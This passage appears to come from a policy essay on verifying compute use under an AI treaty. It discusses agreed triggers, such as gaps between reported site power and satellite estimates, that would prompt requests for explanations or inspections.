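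The two governments could also agree in advance on what should prompt further questions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection under an AI treaty, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a violator that has a powerful protector. In a voluntary scheme, it could trigger a request for an explanation. For example, the staff might ask about any site whose reported power differed from a satellite estimate by more than a factor of 1.4. If each country honestly reported 50 sites, Epoch AI's margin of error would still lead the staff to ask each country about ten of them. A trial would show whether both governments were willing to keep answering such questions, before a treaty made each question a possible accusation.
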